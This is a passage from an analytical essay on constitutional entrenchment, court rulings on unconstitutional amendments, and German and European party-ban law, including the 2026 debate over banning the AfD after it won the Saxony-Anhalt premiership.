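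The Supreme Court struck down this clause in November 1975, in *Indira Nehru Gandhi v. Raj Narain*. Khanna thought the clause violated the principle of free and fair elections, while Chandrachud thought it put one person above the law. Mathew objected that Parliament had decided a legal dispute without applying any law to it. But Gandhi kept her seat, because Parliament had also passed an ordinary statute that retroactively redefined the electoral offences, and she had committed none under the new definitions. Most of the judges refused to test ordinary statutes against the basic structure, so the new definitions stood.

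The 42nd Amendment of 1976 directly attacked the doctrine by declaring that Parliament's power to amend the constitution had no limit and that no court could question an amendment on any ground. In *Minerva Mills v. Union of India* (1980), all five judges struck down both provisions. Chandrachud, by then chief justice, reasoned that Parliament could not use its limited amending power to make that power unlimited. This reasoning blocks the two-step bypass without any self-entrenching wording, because the judges treat the limit on amendment as itself protected from amendment.

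The timing of these two rulings matters when judging the doctrine's strength. Between them, in 1976, the Supreme Court held four to one that detainees could not ask a court for release while the emergency lasted. Khanna alone dissented, and the government later passed him over for chief justice. Voters ended Gandhi's rule in March 1977, and the next government repealed much of the 42nd Amendment by ordinary political means. When the court decided *Minerva Mills*, Gandhi was back in office, but the emergency was over and an election had shown that she could lose.

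### How a court recognises a destructive amendment

Judges who strike down an amendment need to explain how a text can be unconstitutional once parliament has made it part of the constitution. Roznai answers that the people make a constitution and only delegate the power to amend it. In his view, parliament holds this power as a trustee, for a purpose, and may not use it to destroy the constitution. The people can still replace the constitution, but they have to do so themselves and not through the amendment procedure.

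On this theory, a court starts with the express limits in the text. If there are none, it looks for the principles that connect and explain the constitution's provisions as a whole, and asks whether the constitution would still be the same one without the principle under attack. Roznai borrows an analogy from the philosopher Joseph Raz, in which a two-hundred-year-old house may have had many repairs and additions and still be the same house. A court similarly has to decide whether a change amends the constitution or replaces it with another.

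The court can also ask whether parliament is using its amending power in good faith. An amendment is suspect if it decides a single case or puts ordinary legislation in the constitution only to keep judges from reviewing it. The clause protecting Gandhi's election failed this test, and a judge could see that without any theory of India's identity. Where it applies, the test leaves judges less discretion than a search for fundamental principles does.

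Critics object to the search itself. The Turkish scholar Kemal Gözler accepts that some constitutional rules matter more than others morally, but denies that this gives them a higher legal rank, because none of them derives its validity from another. The comparative lawyer Richard Albert fears that ranking the articles makes the text less predictable. Roznai replies that judges consider the constitution as a whole instead of choosing the articles they prefer. But the judges in *Kesavananda* considered the same constitution and listed different basic features.

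Several proposals aim to constrain judges who review amendments. Roznai's doctoral thesis, *Unconstitutional constitutional amendments* (2014), places amendment powers on a spectrum and links the limits on each power to the procedure for using it. An amendment that needed only a bare parliamentary majority would then deserve stricter review than one that passed through two parliaments and a referendum. Rosalind Dixon and David Landau would have judges check their conclusions against the norms of other democracies. Çapar prefers that judges weigh parliament's authority to amend against the court's authority to review in each case. His method requires judges to explain their choice but does not specify how much weight to give either side.

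None of these proposals specifies the baseline against which a court should compare an amendment, which matters a great deal when change is gradual. Suppose that each of five amendments removes a fifth of the remaining judicial independence, and that the court will annul an amendment only if more than half is lost. If the judges compare each amendment with the constitution as it stood the day before, they will uphold all five, even though only 0.8⁵, or about 33%, of the original independence is left. If they compare it with the original constitution, they will annul the fourth, which would leave 41%. Judicial independence cannot be measured this precisely, but courts still face the choice of baseline. In 2010, Colombia's constitutional court considered accumulated effects when it refused to allow a third presidential term.

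### Rulings in Turkey, the Czech Republic and Israel

In February 2008 the Turkish parliament passed two amendments with 411 of its 550 members in favour. One guaranteed equal treatment in public services, and the other barred universities from excluding anyone except on grounds set out in law. Neither mentioned headscarves, but the aim was to let women wear them at university. Opposition deputies challenged the amendments in the Constitutional Court.

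Turkey's constitution let the court review amendments only for their form, meaning the size of the majorities and the timing of the debates, and parliament had met these requirements. But Article 4 forbids anyone to propose changing certain provisions, including the one that makes Turkey a secular state. The court reasoned that a proposal that would in effect change them is invalid from the outset, and therefore defective in form. It annulled both amendments in June 2008, by nine votes to two. The judges had thus reviewed the amendments' content under a rule that limited them to reviewing form. They had also overruled three-quarters of parliament to keep some women out of lecture halls, which is hard to describe as a defence of democracy.

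In 2009, after the Czech government lost a vote of confidence, parliament passed a one-off constitutional act to cut short the term of the lower house and hold an election that October. Most parties wanted the election, and parliament had done the same in 1998. Miloš Melčák, a deputy, complained to the Constitutional Court that he had a right to serve his full term. The Czech constitution forbids changes to the essential requirements of a democratic state governed by law, and in September the court annulled the act for violating that rule, with two judges dissenting.

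The court objected that parliament had made a decision for a single occasion instead of a general rule, and had bypassed the constitution's own procedure for dissolving the house. Parliament responded within days by amending the constitution to give the lower house a general power to dissolve itself. The ruling delayed a harmless election by several months, to May 2010, but the principle behind it has value, because a government that may suspend a constitutional rule once for good reasons can do it again for bad ones.

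Israel's parliament, the Knesset, has adopted a series of Basic Laws instead of a single constitution. An ordinary majority can change most of them. In July 2023 the governing coalition amended one of them by 64 votes to none, while the opposition boycotted the vote. The amendment barred every court from reviewing whether decisions by the government or its ministers were reasonable. Judges had used that standard to overturn arbitrary decisions and improper appointments.

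All fifteen Supreme Court judges heard the case. On 1 January 2024, twelve of them held that the court may review Basic Laws in extreme cases, where the Knesset attacks Israel's character as a Jewish and democratic state. The court struck down the amendment by eight votes to seven. The majority stressed how few other checks Israel has on a government that controls a one-chamber parliament. Some of the minority would have read the amendment narrowly, much as the German court did in 1970.

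Roznai's spectrum suggests that Israel's judges had a stronger case for intervening than Turkey's. The Israeli amendment needed only a bare majority and removed a check on the government that passed it. The Turkish amendments had support from more than one party and widened access to education. Yet the Turkish judges, who could rely on a written eternity clause, voted nine to two to strike down the amendments, while the Israeli judges had no such clause and split eight to seven.

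Austria allows parliament to change the constitution's fundamental principles, but only if voters approve the change in a referendum, as *Militant Democracy in Austria* (Wagrandl 2018) explains. Austria's constitutional court enforced this requirement in 2001, when it annulled a constitutional provision that had declared an entire field of provincial law to be constitutional. A referendum allows fundamental change when voters have really changed their minds, but it gives less protection where the government controls broadcasting and can choose the date of the vote and the wording of the question.

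### Replacing the constitution and taking over the court

An eternity clause limits only amendment, so a movement with enough support can still write a new constitution. Article 146 of Germany's Basic Law provides for this, stating that the Basic Law will lapse when a constitution freely chosen by the German people takes effect. Roznai approves of this, since only parliament is a trustee and the people remain free to replace the constitution. However, it is difficult to tell who speaks for the people.

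Venezuela's Supreme Court faced this question in January 1999. The constitution of 1961 did not provide for a constituent assembly, but President Hugo Chávez wanted one. The judges allowed a referendum on the plan, reasoning that the people's power to make a constitution came before any constitutional text. Chávez's supporters then won more than nine-tenths of the seats in the assembly, which took over much of the work of congress and began to dismiss judges. A theory used to limit parliament had thus helped a president escape constitutional limits. Çapar tries to avoid this result by rejecting unlimited constituent power and subjecting even constitution-makers to basic human rights norms. Hungary's governing party did not need an assembly, because the two-thirds majority it won in 2010 was enough to adopt a new constitution.

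A ban on using amendments to replace a constitution could also have done harm. Roznai notes that Hungary left communism by amending its 1949 constitution, and that Chile left military rule in the same way. If courts had blocked those amendments to preserve the identity of each constitution, they would have protected dictatorships.

Governments can also leave the protected principles alone and change the membership of the court that enforces them. In 2010, two years after the headscarf ruling, Turkey's government enlarged the Constitutional Court from eleven members to seventeen through a package of constitutional amendments that voters approved by referendum. In Honduras, judges themselves set aside an article that the constitution had declared unamendable.

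In January 2019 the Slovak Constitutional Court annulled an amendment that required security checks on judges, although Slovakia's constitution has no eternity clause. *Introduction* (2019), the opening article of a journal issue on unamendability in Europe, treats this as a break with earlier practice, because no European court had previously annulled an amendment on the basis of an unwritten core. In December 2020 parliament amended the constitution to forbid the court to review constitutional laws. India's judges struck down a very similar prohibition in 1980, but by then they had had seven years to establish their doctrine, and an election had intervened.

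Pakistan went further in November 2025. Its Supreme Court had held ten years earlier that it could review amendments that undermined the constitution's main features. The 27th Amendment created a Federal Constitutional Court and transferred constitutional cases to it. The president appointed the court's first chief justice on the prime minister's advice. Any challenge to the amendment would now go to judges whose posts it had created. Two Supreme Court judges resigned in protest at the amendment.

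### Bangladesh and the protection of the wrong things

People who write eternity clauses are no wiser than other legislators. In 1861 the US Congress approved the Corwin Amendment, which would have permanently barred Congress from abolishing slavery, but too few states ratified it. Portugal's socialists made public ownership unamendable in 1976 and regretted it by 1989. In *Necrocracy or Democracy?*, Roznai discusses the objection that such clauses let the dead govern the living and may push the living towards revolution.

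In Bangladesh, a governing party used entrenchment for its own benefit. Since 1996 the constitution had required a non-party caretaker government to run the country before each election, because neither main party trusted the other to hold a fair one. In May 2011 the Supreme Court held by four votes to three that the arrangement was unconstitutional because it put unelected people in power. The court's short order allowed two more elections under the old system, but in June the government of Sheikh Hasina, which held far more than two-thirds of the seats, passed the Fifteenth Amendment and abolished caretaker governments at once.

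The same amendment added Article 7B, which made the preamble, the fundamental rights, the state's founding principles and all other "basic structures" unamendable. Article 7B also protected a new article requiring government offices to display a portrait of Hasina's father, the country's first leader. Article 7A made it sedition to undermine citizens' confidence in the constitution.

Hasina's party could defend each part of this package. A court had rejected caretaker governments, India had a basic structure doctrine, and many democracies have eternity clauses. Together, the changes left the government in charge during elections it was contesting, and protected much of the constitution but not the fairness of those elections. The main opposition party boycotted the January 2014 election, and more than half of the 300 seats had only one candidate. Hasina stayed in office until mass protests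 drove her out in August 2024.

Roznai argues that a later parliament may legally repeal an "unamendable amendment" such as Article 7B like any other, because parliament cannot give an amendment more authority than parliament has. The argument is sensible, and drafters of such clauses should consider it, but it was of little use to an opposition that could not win seats.

In December 2024, Bangladesh's High Court struck down Articles 7A and 7B and the abolition of caretaker governments. In November 2025, the Supreme Court's highest bench reversed its 2011 ruling and restored the caretaker system, with effect after the election due in February 2026. Both rulings came after the government they would have restrained had fallen. The basic structure doctrine had served both authoritarian and democratic purposes in Bangladesh within fifteen years. Golia (2026), in *Symposium on Militant Constitutionalism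 Part III*, argues that the legal concepts courts use to defend a constitution can serve either purpose, depending on the institutions and political culture around them.

### Protecting the guardian

Germany's eternity clause does not mention the Constitutional Court, and until recently the Basic Law contained little about how the court was organised. An ordinary majority in the Bundestag could have added a third panel of judges and filled it with allies, or changed how long judges serve. After seeing what happened to the courts in Hungary and Poland, the mainstream parties agreed to close this gap. The Bundestag passed the amendment by 600 votes to 69 on 19 December 2024, and the chamber of the states approved it the next day.

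The Basic Law now requires the court to have two panels of eight judges, who serve a single twelve-year term and must retire at 68. It also guarantees the court's independence and its right to set its own procedure, and makes its decisions binding on all other state bodies. Changing any of this takes a two-thirds majority in each chamber.

The drafters left out the rule that electing a judge requires a two-thirds majority. This rule forces the parties to agree on moderate candidates, but it remains in an ordinary statute, which an ordinary majority can amend. A government could therefore lower the threshold and then fill each vacancy with its own supporters. This would take time, as step-by-step subversion usually does, because the chamber of the states elects half of the judges and terms last twelve years.

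Entrenching the rule would have created a different danger, because a party with just over a third of the seats could then block every judicial election and leave the court short of judges. The amendment deals with this by allowing a statute under which one chamber may elect a judge if the other fails to do so in time. A party that could block elections in both chambers would defeat this solution. Mainstream parties can also block elections. In July 2025 the Bundestag called off the election of three judges because too many Christian Democrats refused to vote for a candidate their coalition partner had proposed, and it filled the posts only in September.

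Completing the court's protection became harder after the election of February 2025, when the far-right AfD and the Left Party together won 216 of the 630 seats in the Bundestag, six more than a third. Any further amendment to protect the court now needs votes from one of them. A future two-thirds majority could also undo the 2024 protections, unless the judges decided that the eternity clause covers their own court.

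## Party bans: the legal tests and the German cases

An eternity clause limits what a party can do once it has the votes to amend the constitution, while Article 21(2) of Germany's Basic Law allows the Federal Constitutional Court to dissolve a party before it wins them. The court has banned only two parties in its 75 years, in 1952 and 1956, according to Tageblatt's *Debatte über AfD-Verbot* (2026). It may soon have to consider banning a third. On 8 December 2026 the parliament of Saxony-Anhalt, a state in eastern Germany, elected a premier from the far-right AfD, and ten of the country's sixteen states want to examine whether the party meets the legal test for a ban.

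### How a ban works

Under Article 21(2), a party's aims or its supporters' behaviour can show that it is unconstitutional. Only the Bundestag, the Bundesrat (the chamber of the states) and the federal government can bring a case against a national party. A state government can apply on its own only against a party that operates solely in that state. Either chamber can decide to apply by an ordinary majority. Nobody is obliged to apply, because the court ruled in 1956 that the decision was a matter for the applicants' political judgement.

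Until the court has ruled, no other authority may treat a party as illegal. Ordinary associations do not have this protection. In 1994 the court rejected applications to ban two small neo-Nazi groups because they were too insubstantial to count as parties. Within months the authorities banned both as associations.

The court first reads the party's response and decides whether the case deserves a full hearing. Any decision against the party needs a two-thirds majority, or six of the eight judges, so three judges can block it.

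If the application succeeds, the court must dissolve the party and forbid anyone to set up a successor, and it may confiscate the party's assets for public purposes. It can also limit the ban to a self-contained part of the party, such as a state branch. Members of the Bundestag lose their seats if they belonged to the party at any time between the application and the judgment, so they cannot keep them by resigning from the party just before the judgment. Seats won through party lists stay empty until the next election. Constituencies that lose their member vote again, but the ousted members may not stand.

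Empty seats also help the remaining parties, because they need fewer votes to pass a law when fewer deputies are voting. The arrests of March 1933 had the same effect in the Reichstag. A party ban, though, first requires persuading judges, who gain no voting power from the empty seats.

### The two bans of the 1950s

In November 1951 Konrad Adenauer's government applied for bans on the Socialist Reich Party and the Communist Party. Former Nazis had founded the Socialist Reich Party two years earlier. One of its leaders was Otto Ernst Remer, who had helped put down the July 1944 plot against Hitler. The party had won 11% of the vote in Lower Saxony in May 1951 and was growing.

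The Federal Constitutional Court banned the Socialist Reich Party in October 1952, after eleven months of proceedings. The judges compared the party's leaders, internal organisation and programme with those of the Nazi party and found a close resemblance. They reasoned that a party that runs itself by command will probably run a state in the same way. The leaders had announced the party's dissolution a few weeks earlier, but the court went ahead because otherwise any party could escape a ban by dissolving itself and starting again. It also cancelled the party's seats in the Bundestag and the state parliaments.

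This judgment gave the first legal definition of the free democratic basic order. The court's list of principles included human rights, the separation of powers, independent courts, responsible government and the right of several parties to compete and form an opposition. Most parties want to change something on a list this long, and later judges shortened it.

The Communist case took almost five years. The party had won 5.7% of the vote in 1949 but only 2.2% in 1953, too little for any seats in the Bundestag. In August 1956 the court ruled that a party may reject the constitution's highest principles and teach that a revolution will one day abolish them, but becomes unconstitutional when it adopts an actively aggressive attitude towards the existing order and works to bring it down. The judges found that the Communists met this test, partly because the party had called for the revolutionary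 overthrow of Adenauer's government.

The judges held that a party could be unconstitutional even if it had no prospect of achieving its aims in the foreseeable future. This made the test easy to apply, since they did not have to predict whether the Communists could succeed, but it also allowed the state to dissolve a party that voters had already abandoned. The ban on successor parties proved less strict than it looked. In 1968 former members founded the German Communist Party, with a similar name and a more cautious programme, and the authorities allowed it to operate.

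### Informants in the NPD

All three possible applicants asked the court in early 2001 to ban the National Democratic Party (NPD), a neo-Nazi party founded in 1964. The court cancelled its hearings in January 2002, after learning that a party official whose statements supported the case had been an informant for the domestic intelligence service. More informants came to light, some on the party's governing boards. Theil (2017), in *A Vote of Confidence for the German Democratic Order*, identifies these high-ranking informants as the main reason the case failed.

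In March 2003 three of the seven judges hearing the case concluded that it could not fairly continue. A state that has agents in a party's leadership may have helped to produce the statements it cites as evidence, and the agents may also learn how the party plans to defend itself. The other four judges wanted to continue, but continuing counted as a decision against the party and needed six votes. The case therefore ended without a ruling on whether the NPD was unconstitutional.

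The ruling created a practical problem for any later applicant. Intelligence services can use informants to find out what the leaders of a party they suspect say in private, but the closer an informant gets to the leadership, the more he or she damages a later ban case. The headnotes of the Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of the Second Senate of 17 January 2017* (2017) describe freedom from state interference and a fair trial as indispensable in such proceedings. The state has to withdraw its informants from the party's leadership by the time it announces that it intends to apply for a ban.

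### Too weak to ban

The Bundesrat tried again to have the NPD banned in December 2013, this time alone, after the interior ministers had withdrawn their informants from the party's leadership. The court found in January 2017 that the NPD wanted to replace the constitutional order with an authoritarian state for an ethnically defined people. Citizens with foreign ancestry would have had fewer rights, which violates human dignity. The court also narrowed its definition of the free democratic basic order to three elements, dignity, democracy and the rule of law. The NPD opposed all three, but the court unanimously refused to ban it.

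The reason was a new requirement that the Federal Constitutional Court called potentiality, which roughly means potential for success. The court explains that there must be "specific and weighty indications" that the party could possibly achieve its aims. The party does not have to pose a concrete danger yet, but if nothing suggests that it might succeed, the constitution does not need the protection of a ban. The court expressly abandoned the contrary rule of 1956.

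Membership, money, election results, seats and influence on public debate count as indications. Violence and intimidation also count, since even a small party can frighten opponents out of local politics. The NPD had won 1.3% of the vote in the 2013 federal election and had lost its last seats in a state parliament in 2016. The judges found isolated cases of intimidation but no area that the party dominated.

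Under this rule, the Communist ban of 1956 would have been much harder to justify. The Socialist Reich Party, with 11% of the vote in one state and rising support, would probably still have met the test. The change protects fringe parties that pose no threat and makes it harder for an insecure government to ban small rivals, but the state now has to wait until an anti-democratic party has become fairly strong.

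### Taking away the money

According to a research note by the Landtag Rheinland-Pfalz (2024), a state parliament, the judges hinted that parliament could amend the constitution to allow milder sanctions. The Bundestag and Bundesrat did so within six months, adopting Article 21(3) in July 2017. It excludes from state funding any party whose aims or supporters' behaviour are "oriented towards" undermining or abolishing the free democratic basic order, even if the party has no potential to succeed. The same three bodies can apply for exclusion, and six judges must again agree.

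All three applied against the NPD in 2019, and in January 2024 the court excluded the party, by then called Die Heimat, from state funding for six years. This was the first use of the power, according to DW's *Top German court strips financing of extreme-right party*. The financial effect was small because, as JURIST's *German Constitutional Court bans state funding for far-right party* (2024) points out, Die Heimat had won too few votes to receive direct payments in recent years. It mainly lost tax advantages, such as relief on donations.

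A funding exclusion would cost a large party far more. The AfD receives over €10 million a year in public money, and BBC's *German court ban on state funding for Heimat seen as model* (2024) shows how quickly people began to discuss the ruling as a precedent. But an exclusion is not much easier to win against the AfD than a ban. The applicants would not have to prove potential for success, the element missing in the NPD's case, but that is the easiest thing to prove about a party that has just won 44% of the vote in a state. They would still have to prove the party's aims. Judges and the public may accept an exclusion more readily than a ban, because it leaves voters their party.

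### The European tests

A party that loses its case in Germany can complain to the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg. That court set out its own test in *Refah Partisi v. Turkey* (2003). Refah, the Islamist Welfare Party, won 22% of the vote in Turkey's December 1995 election and led a coalition government from June 1996. A prosecutor applied for its dissolution in May 1997, while it was still in office. The following month, the army pressed Refah's leader, Necmettin Erbakan, to resign as prime minister. The Turkish Constitutional Court dissolved the party in January 1998.

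The Strasbourg judges asked whether there was plausible evidence that the danger to democracy was sufficiently imminent, whether the party was responsible for the speeches and acts in question, and whether these added up to a clear picture of a society incompatible with democracy. They unanimously upheld the ban. Refah's leaders had proposed separate legal systems for different religious communities and had spoken of introducing sharia, and some of its politicians had left open the use of force. The court considered the danger imminent because the party was already in government and its support was growing, with one poll in January 1997 putting it at 38%.

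The judgment contains two principles that matter beyond Turkey. First, a party may campaign to change the constitution, but only by lawful and democratic means and only for a change that is compatible with democracy. Second, a state may act before a party has taken power and begun to carry out its plans.

The Venice Commission, a body of constitutional lawyers that advises the Council of Europe, sets a stricter test. Its 1999 guidelines accept a ban only on parties that use or advocate violence to overthrow the democratic order. Peacefully advocating a different constitution should not be enough to get a party banned. Before applying for a ban, a government should consider whether the danger is real and whether a milder measure would deal with it. The guidelines are not legally binding.

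| Test | What the party must want or do | How great the danger must be |
|---|---|---|
| German court, 1956 | Work aggressively against the free democratic basic order | No prospect of success needed |
| German court, 2017 | Work towards undermining or abolishing that order | Success must at least appear possible |
| *Refah*, 2003 | Stand for a society incompatible with democracy | Sufficiently imminent |
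| Venice Commission, 1999 | Use or advocate violence to overthrow democracy | Real, with no milder remedy |

*Mixed Signals of Europeanization*, an article on the NPD judgment, argues that the German requirement is still too low by Strasbourg's standard. Germany requires a possibility of success, which is clearly less than the imminent danger Strasbourg requires. In practice the difference may be small for a party that is already governing somewhere, as Refah was.

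The Venice guidelines are poorly suited to preventing step-by-step subversion. A party that plans to take over the courts through appointments and statutes does not need violence, so it would remain legal under the guidelines throughout. The other three tests depend on the party's aims, so a court can act before the party takes its first step. But these tests work only if judges can discover those aims, and a cautious party can keep them out of its programme. The German court therefore also considers what leaders and ordinary members say and do, and it has to decide which of them speak for the party.

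### Müller's timing problem

Jan-Werner Müller has pointed out that a democracy can usually ban a party only while it does not need to. When extremists have 2% of the vote, the other parties can easily agree to apply for a ban and the police will enforce the judgment, but the extremists are not going to win anyway. When they have 40%, they may help to choose the judges, other parties may need their votes, and millions of people would see a ban as stealing an election.

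The 2017 judgment requires the court to refuse a ban when a party is too weak to achieve its aims, which is exactly when a ban would be easy to carry out. It is less certain that any stronger party would be too strong to ban. Some parties are strong enough to be a threat but still weak enough to ban, and the Socialist Reich Party was probably one of them when the court dissolved it.

How long a party stays in that range matters as much as how wide the range is. The AfD doubled its share of the federal vote from about 10% in 2021 to 21% in 2025. The second NPD case lasted three years and the funding case more than four. A party growing as fast as the AfD could be barely strong enough to ban when the applicants file and too strong by the time the court rules. A faster procedure would help, but the Communist and NPD cases were slow partly because the judges had to examine a lot of evidence and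 give the party a fair chance to answer it.

### The evidence against the AfD

The AfD began in 2013 as a party of economists opposed to the euro and moved steadily to the right. In 2021 the domestic intelligence agency, the Federal Office for the Protection of the Constitution, classified it as a suspected extremist party. This classification allows the agency to use informants and intercept communications. An administrative court in Cologne upheld the classification in 2022, and a higher court in Münster did so in May 2024. The Münster judges found reason to suspect that a significant part of the party wanted to give German citizens with foreign ancestry a lower legal status. In 2025 the Federal Administrative Court refused to allow a further appeal.

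In May 2025 the agency went further and classified the whole party as confirmed right-wing extremist. The AfD sued, and the agency agreed to suspend the new label while the Cologne court considered an urgent application. Hearings in the main case are due to start in March 2027, according to Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *Mehrere Bundesländer wollen Aussichten für AfD-Verbot prüfen*.

These rulings do not settle whether the party is unconstitutional. An administrative court decides whether an agency has good enough grounds to watch a party, and reasonable suspicion can be enough. The Constitutional Court would have to be convinced of the party's aims and would examine the evidence for itself, though much of that evidence would be the same. A party that treats some citizens as less German than others comes close to the NPD's idea of the people, which the Constitutional Court held in 2017 to violate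 human dignity.

The Society for Civil Rights, a German organisation that brings constitutional cases, published its own assessment of a possible AfD ban in June 2026. Abendzeitung's *Gutachten* (2026) reports that the society's researchers analysed the party's programmes, its motions in parliament and statements by its officials. According to the International Bar Association's *Germany reckons with constitutional power to ban parties following AfD election victory*, they used more than three million data points and concluded that a ban would in all likelihood succeed. They found that the party intends to use criminal law to suppress its opponents, and that an AfD government would violate the dignity of five groups of people, including asylum seekers and Germans with a migrant background. They also found that the party has the means to carry out its plans.

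A search through millions of items will turn up many extreme remarks in a party with tens of thousands of members, so the size of the collection is less impressive than it sounds. The court will want to know whether the remarks represent the party. Motions and programmes are better evidence of this than speeches because the party has formally adopted them. An outside report also has an advantage over an intelligence file because nobody can suspect its compilers of having written the party's statements.

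In August at least 1,051 jurists signed an open letter demanding that politicians start ban proceedings against the AfD without delay, according to ntv's *Über 1000 Juristen fordern Verbotsverfahren gegen die AfD* (2026). They wrote that there was a duty to act, whereas the 1956 ruling gave applicants more freedom to decide whether to seek a ban. The signatories can reply that the power to ban parties offers no protection if it may not be used against a weak party and nobody is willing to use it against a strong one.

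### The vote in Saxony-Anhalt

On 6 September 2026 the AfD won 43.8% of the vote in Saxony-Anhalt and 39 of the 83 seats in the state parliament. The state's intelligence office had already classified the party's branch there as confirmed extremist. On 8 December the AfD's candidate for premier, Ulrich Siegmund, received 41 votes in the first secret ballot, one short of a majority, and won the second with 44. Xinhua's *AfD wins first German state premiership in Saxony-Anhalt* (2026) notes that at least five members of other parties must have voted for him, though nobody can tell which. The Social Democrats, the Greens and the Left walked out before he took the oath, as Deutschlandfunk's *AfD-Politiker Siegmund vereidigt* (2026) reports. He will need votes from other parties to pass any law.

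Chancellor Friedrich Merz called the election a watershed, though a democratically and legally sound one. It is very strong evidence of the party's potential for success, and brings the party closer to the position Refah was in when the Turkish prosecutor acted.

The AfD's victory in Saxony-Anhalt has also affected the bodies that can apply for a ban and the offices that supply their evidence. Siegmund's government now casts the state's four votes in the Bundesrat. Four votes out of 69 cannot stop an application, but two or three more such victories would make a majority for one noticeably harder to find. The state's intelligence office is a department of its interior ministry, so the AfD can supervise the officials who classified it as extremist. Other states may become reluctant to share intelligence with that office.

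Ten states currently support a proposal to set up a joint working group with the federal government, which would collect evidence and examine both banning the AfD and excluding it from state funding. The Bundesrat is due to consider the proposal on 18 December. The ten states have 42 votes, and 35 are needed to pass it. Supporting a review does not commit them to applying for a ban or a funding exclusion. North Rhine-Westphalia's Christian Democratic premier, Hendrik Wüst, backs the review but has warned that a ban cannot be the answer to the election of an AfD premier. Without his state's six votes, the other nine would still have 36, enough to pass the proposal.

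The Social Democrats, Greens and Left won 269 of the Bundestag's 630 seats in 2025, so a ban application from the Bundestag would need support from Christian Democrats. Their parliamentary leader, Thorsten Frei, fears that an application would have the opposite of its intended effect. The federal government is a coalition of Christian Democrats and Social Democrats, so both would have to agree before it could apply.

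### Whether to apply

Supporters of an application stress that a court would decide the question. Politicians who compete with the AfD would present the evidence, but six independent judges would have to accept it, and the party could answer every charge in public. Accetti and Zuckerman's worry about rivals deciding who counts as an enemy has less force here than it had in Czechoslovakia in 1933. Tim Klüssendorf, the Social Democrats' general secretary, adds that the party may one day sweep away those who rely on argument alone. The *Refah* judgment supports him in part, since it allows a state to act before a party has carried out its plans.

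Boris Rhein, the Christian Democratic premier of Hesse, thinks an application to ban the AfD would probably fail and wants to wait for the Cologne hearings. If an application failed, the AfD could tell voters that the highest court had examined the party and cleared it, even if the judges had stopped the case over informants, as in 2003, and had decided nothing about the party's aims. A successful application would empty most of the AfD's 152 seats in the Bundestag without changing the minds of the more than ten million people who voted for it in February 2025. Correctiv's *Debatte um AfD-Verbot* cites a May 2026 poll in which 47% of respondents opposed a ban and 38% supported one.

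The Venice Commission recommends considering milder measures first. Besides a funding exclusion, the applicants could ask the court to ban only the state branches with the worst records. But members could carry on through the rest of the party, and the judges would have to treat a branch as separate from an organisation whose leaders share its platforms. The federal government can also force a state to obey federal law, if the Bundesrat consents. It has never done so, although MOZ's *Union droht der AfD mit den schärfsten Schwertern* reports that Merz said after the September election that he was prepared to. This power is better targeted than a ban because it responds to something a government has done. But it is of little use against a government that replaces officials, cuts grants to its critics and leaves posts vacant without breaking any law.

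The likely timetable is a reason to start preparing an application now. The working group is supposed to report by November 2027. If an application followed in early 2028 and took as long as the second NPD case, the judgment would come in early 2031, two years after the next federal election is due and in the year when Saxony-Anhalt next elects its parliament. The applicants can collect evidence now and still decide against seeking a ban if the evidence of the AfD's aims turns out to be weak. Waiting for the Cologne court before starting to collect it would delay a judgment further, to a time when the AfD may have a say in whether an application is made and in the choice of judges.

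## What bans and candidate exclusions have achieved, and how they are misused

The political scientists Angela Bourne and Fernando Casal Bértoa surveyed 37 European democracies and found that 20, including Germany, had banned at least one party between 1945 and 2015, as Bourne recounts in Verfassungsblog's *Party Bans and Populism in Europe* (2024). The effects of these bans are harder to establish, because a banned party may keep its voters under a new name or return with different aims.

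### Bans in 37 European democracies

The survey counts 52 party bans, leaving out France, whose total the researchers could not verify. Turkey accounts for 16. Half of the banned parties were tiny and could win one or two per cent of the vote at most. Another 14 were large enough to influence elections or coalitions, among them Turkey's Refah and Belgium's Vlaams Blok. Seven were former ruling parties, such as Italy's Fascists and the communist parties of Latvia and Lithuania. Nationalist parties of regional minorities were banned most often, 21 times.

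Of the 26 countries with an authoritarian past, 15 had banned a party (58%), compared with five of the other 11 (45%). Bourne and Casal Bértoa treat these rates as similar, which is reasonable with so few countries. Many scholars had expected countries with an authoritarian past to ban parties more readily. New or incomplete democracies imposed 33 of the 52 bans, although most such countries banned no parties.

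The reasons for banning parties have changed. Early post-war governments used bans to stop fascists and communists from taking power. Most of the parties that European courts have banned since the 1990s had no prospect of governing, and the legal scholar Gur Bligh explains these bans as attempts to deny extremists the respectability of a place in parliament. Since the NPD judgment of 2017, that purpose has not been enough to justify a ban in Germany.

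The survey leaves out failed applications and bans on technical grounds, such as missing accounts or too few members. Bourne and Casal Bértoa think governments in their sample rarely abused the technical rules. Outside Europe, Thai judges dissolved a popular opposition party over a loan.

### What happens to the votes

Opponents of bans expect them to create martyrs and radicalise a party's members, while supporters expect them to deter others and reward moderation. Bourne and Rijpkema (2022) point out in *Militant Democracy, Populism, Illiberalism* that researchers have seldom tested these often-repeated arguments.

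In *Prescribing Democracy?*, Casal Bértoa and Bourne compared elections before and after bans in Turkey, Germany and Spain on parties that had averaged at least 1% of the national vote. Their main measure is electoral volatility, which is half the sum of all parties' gains and losses in vote share. If a party with 20% disappears and two others gain 12 and 8 points, volatility is (20 + 12 + 8) / 2 = 20. They also calculated the "effective number" of parties, which is 1 divided by the sum of the squared shares. Two equal parties give 1 / (0.5² + 0.5²) = 2, and adding a small third party raises the figure only slightly.

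The bans on small parties had little effect on electoral volatility. West Germany's Communist ban accounted for 1.1 points of the volatility in the 1957 election. Bans on larger parties had a noticeable effect if no successor was ready. After Turkey banned Refah in 1998, most of its voters moved to the new Virtue Party, and volatility stayed at 22. After the ban on Virtue in 2001, volatility rose to 43 and the effective number of parties in parliament fell from 4.9 to 1.8.

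The second ban cannot be credited with all of that change, because Turkey also had a severe financial crisis in 2001 and voters voted out every party in the governing coalition. The study covers only three countries and has no comparison group, so it cannot separate the effect of a ban from everything else that happened between two elections. Volatility also depends on how the researcher classifies successor parties. If a successor wins the same 20% as the banned party, volatility is zero if the researcher counts it as the old party and 20 if the researcher counts it as a new one. Neither measure shows whether democracy became safer.

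### Batasuna: the violence disappeared

Herri Batasuna wanted an independent Basque state and was the political ally of ETA, an armed group that killed more than 800 people. It usually won 10% to 18% of the vote in Basque elections. In June 2002 Spain's parliament passed a law on parties with Batasuna in mind. The law allows a party to be banned for its conduct, so a party may campaign for independence but may not repeatedly and seriously support terrorism. The government and the public prosecutor applied for a ban, and a special chamber of the Supreme Court unanimously dissolved the party in March 2003. The European Court of Human Rights upheld the ban in 2009.

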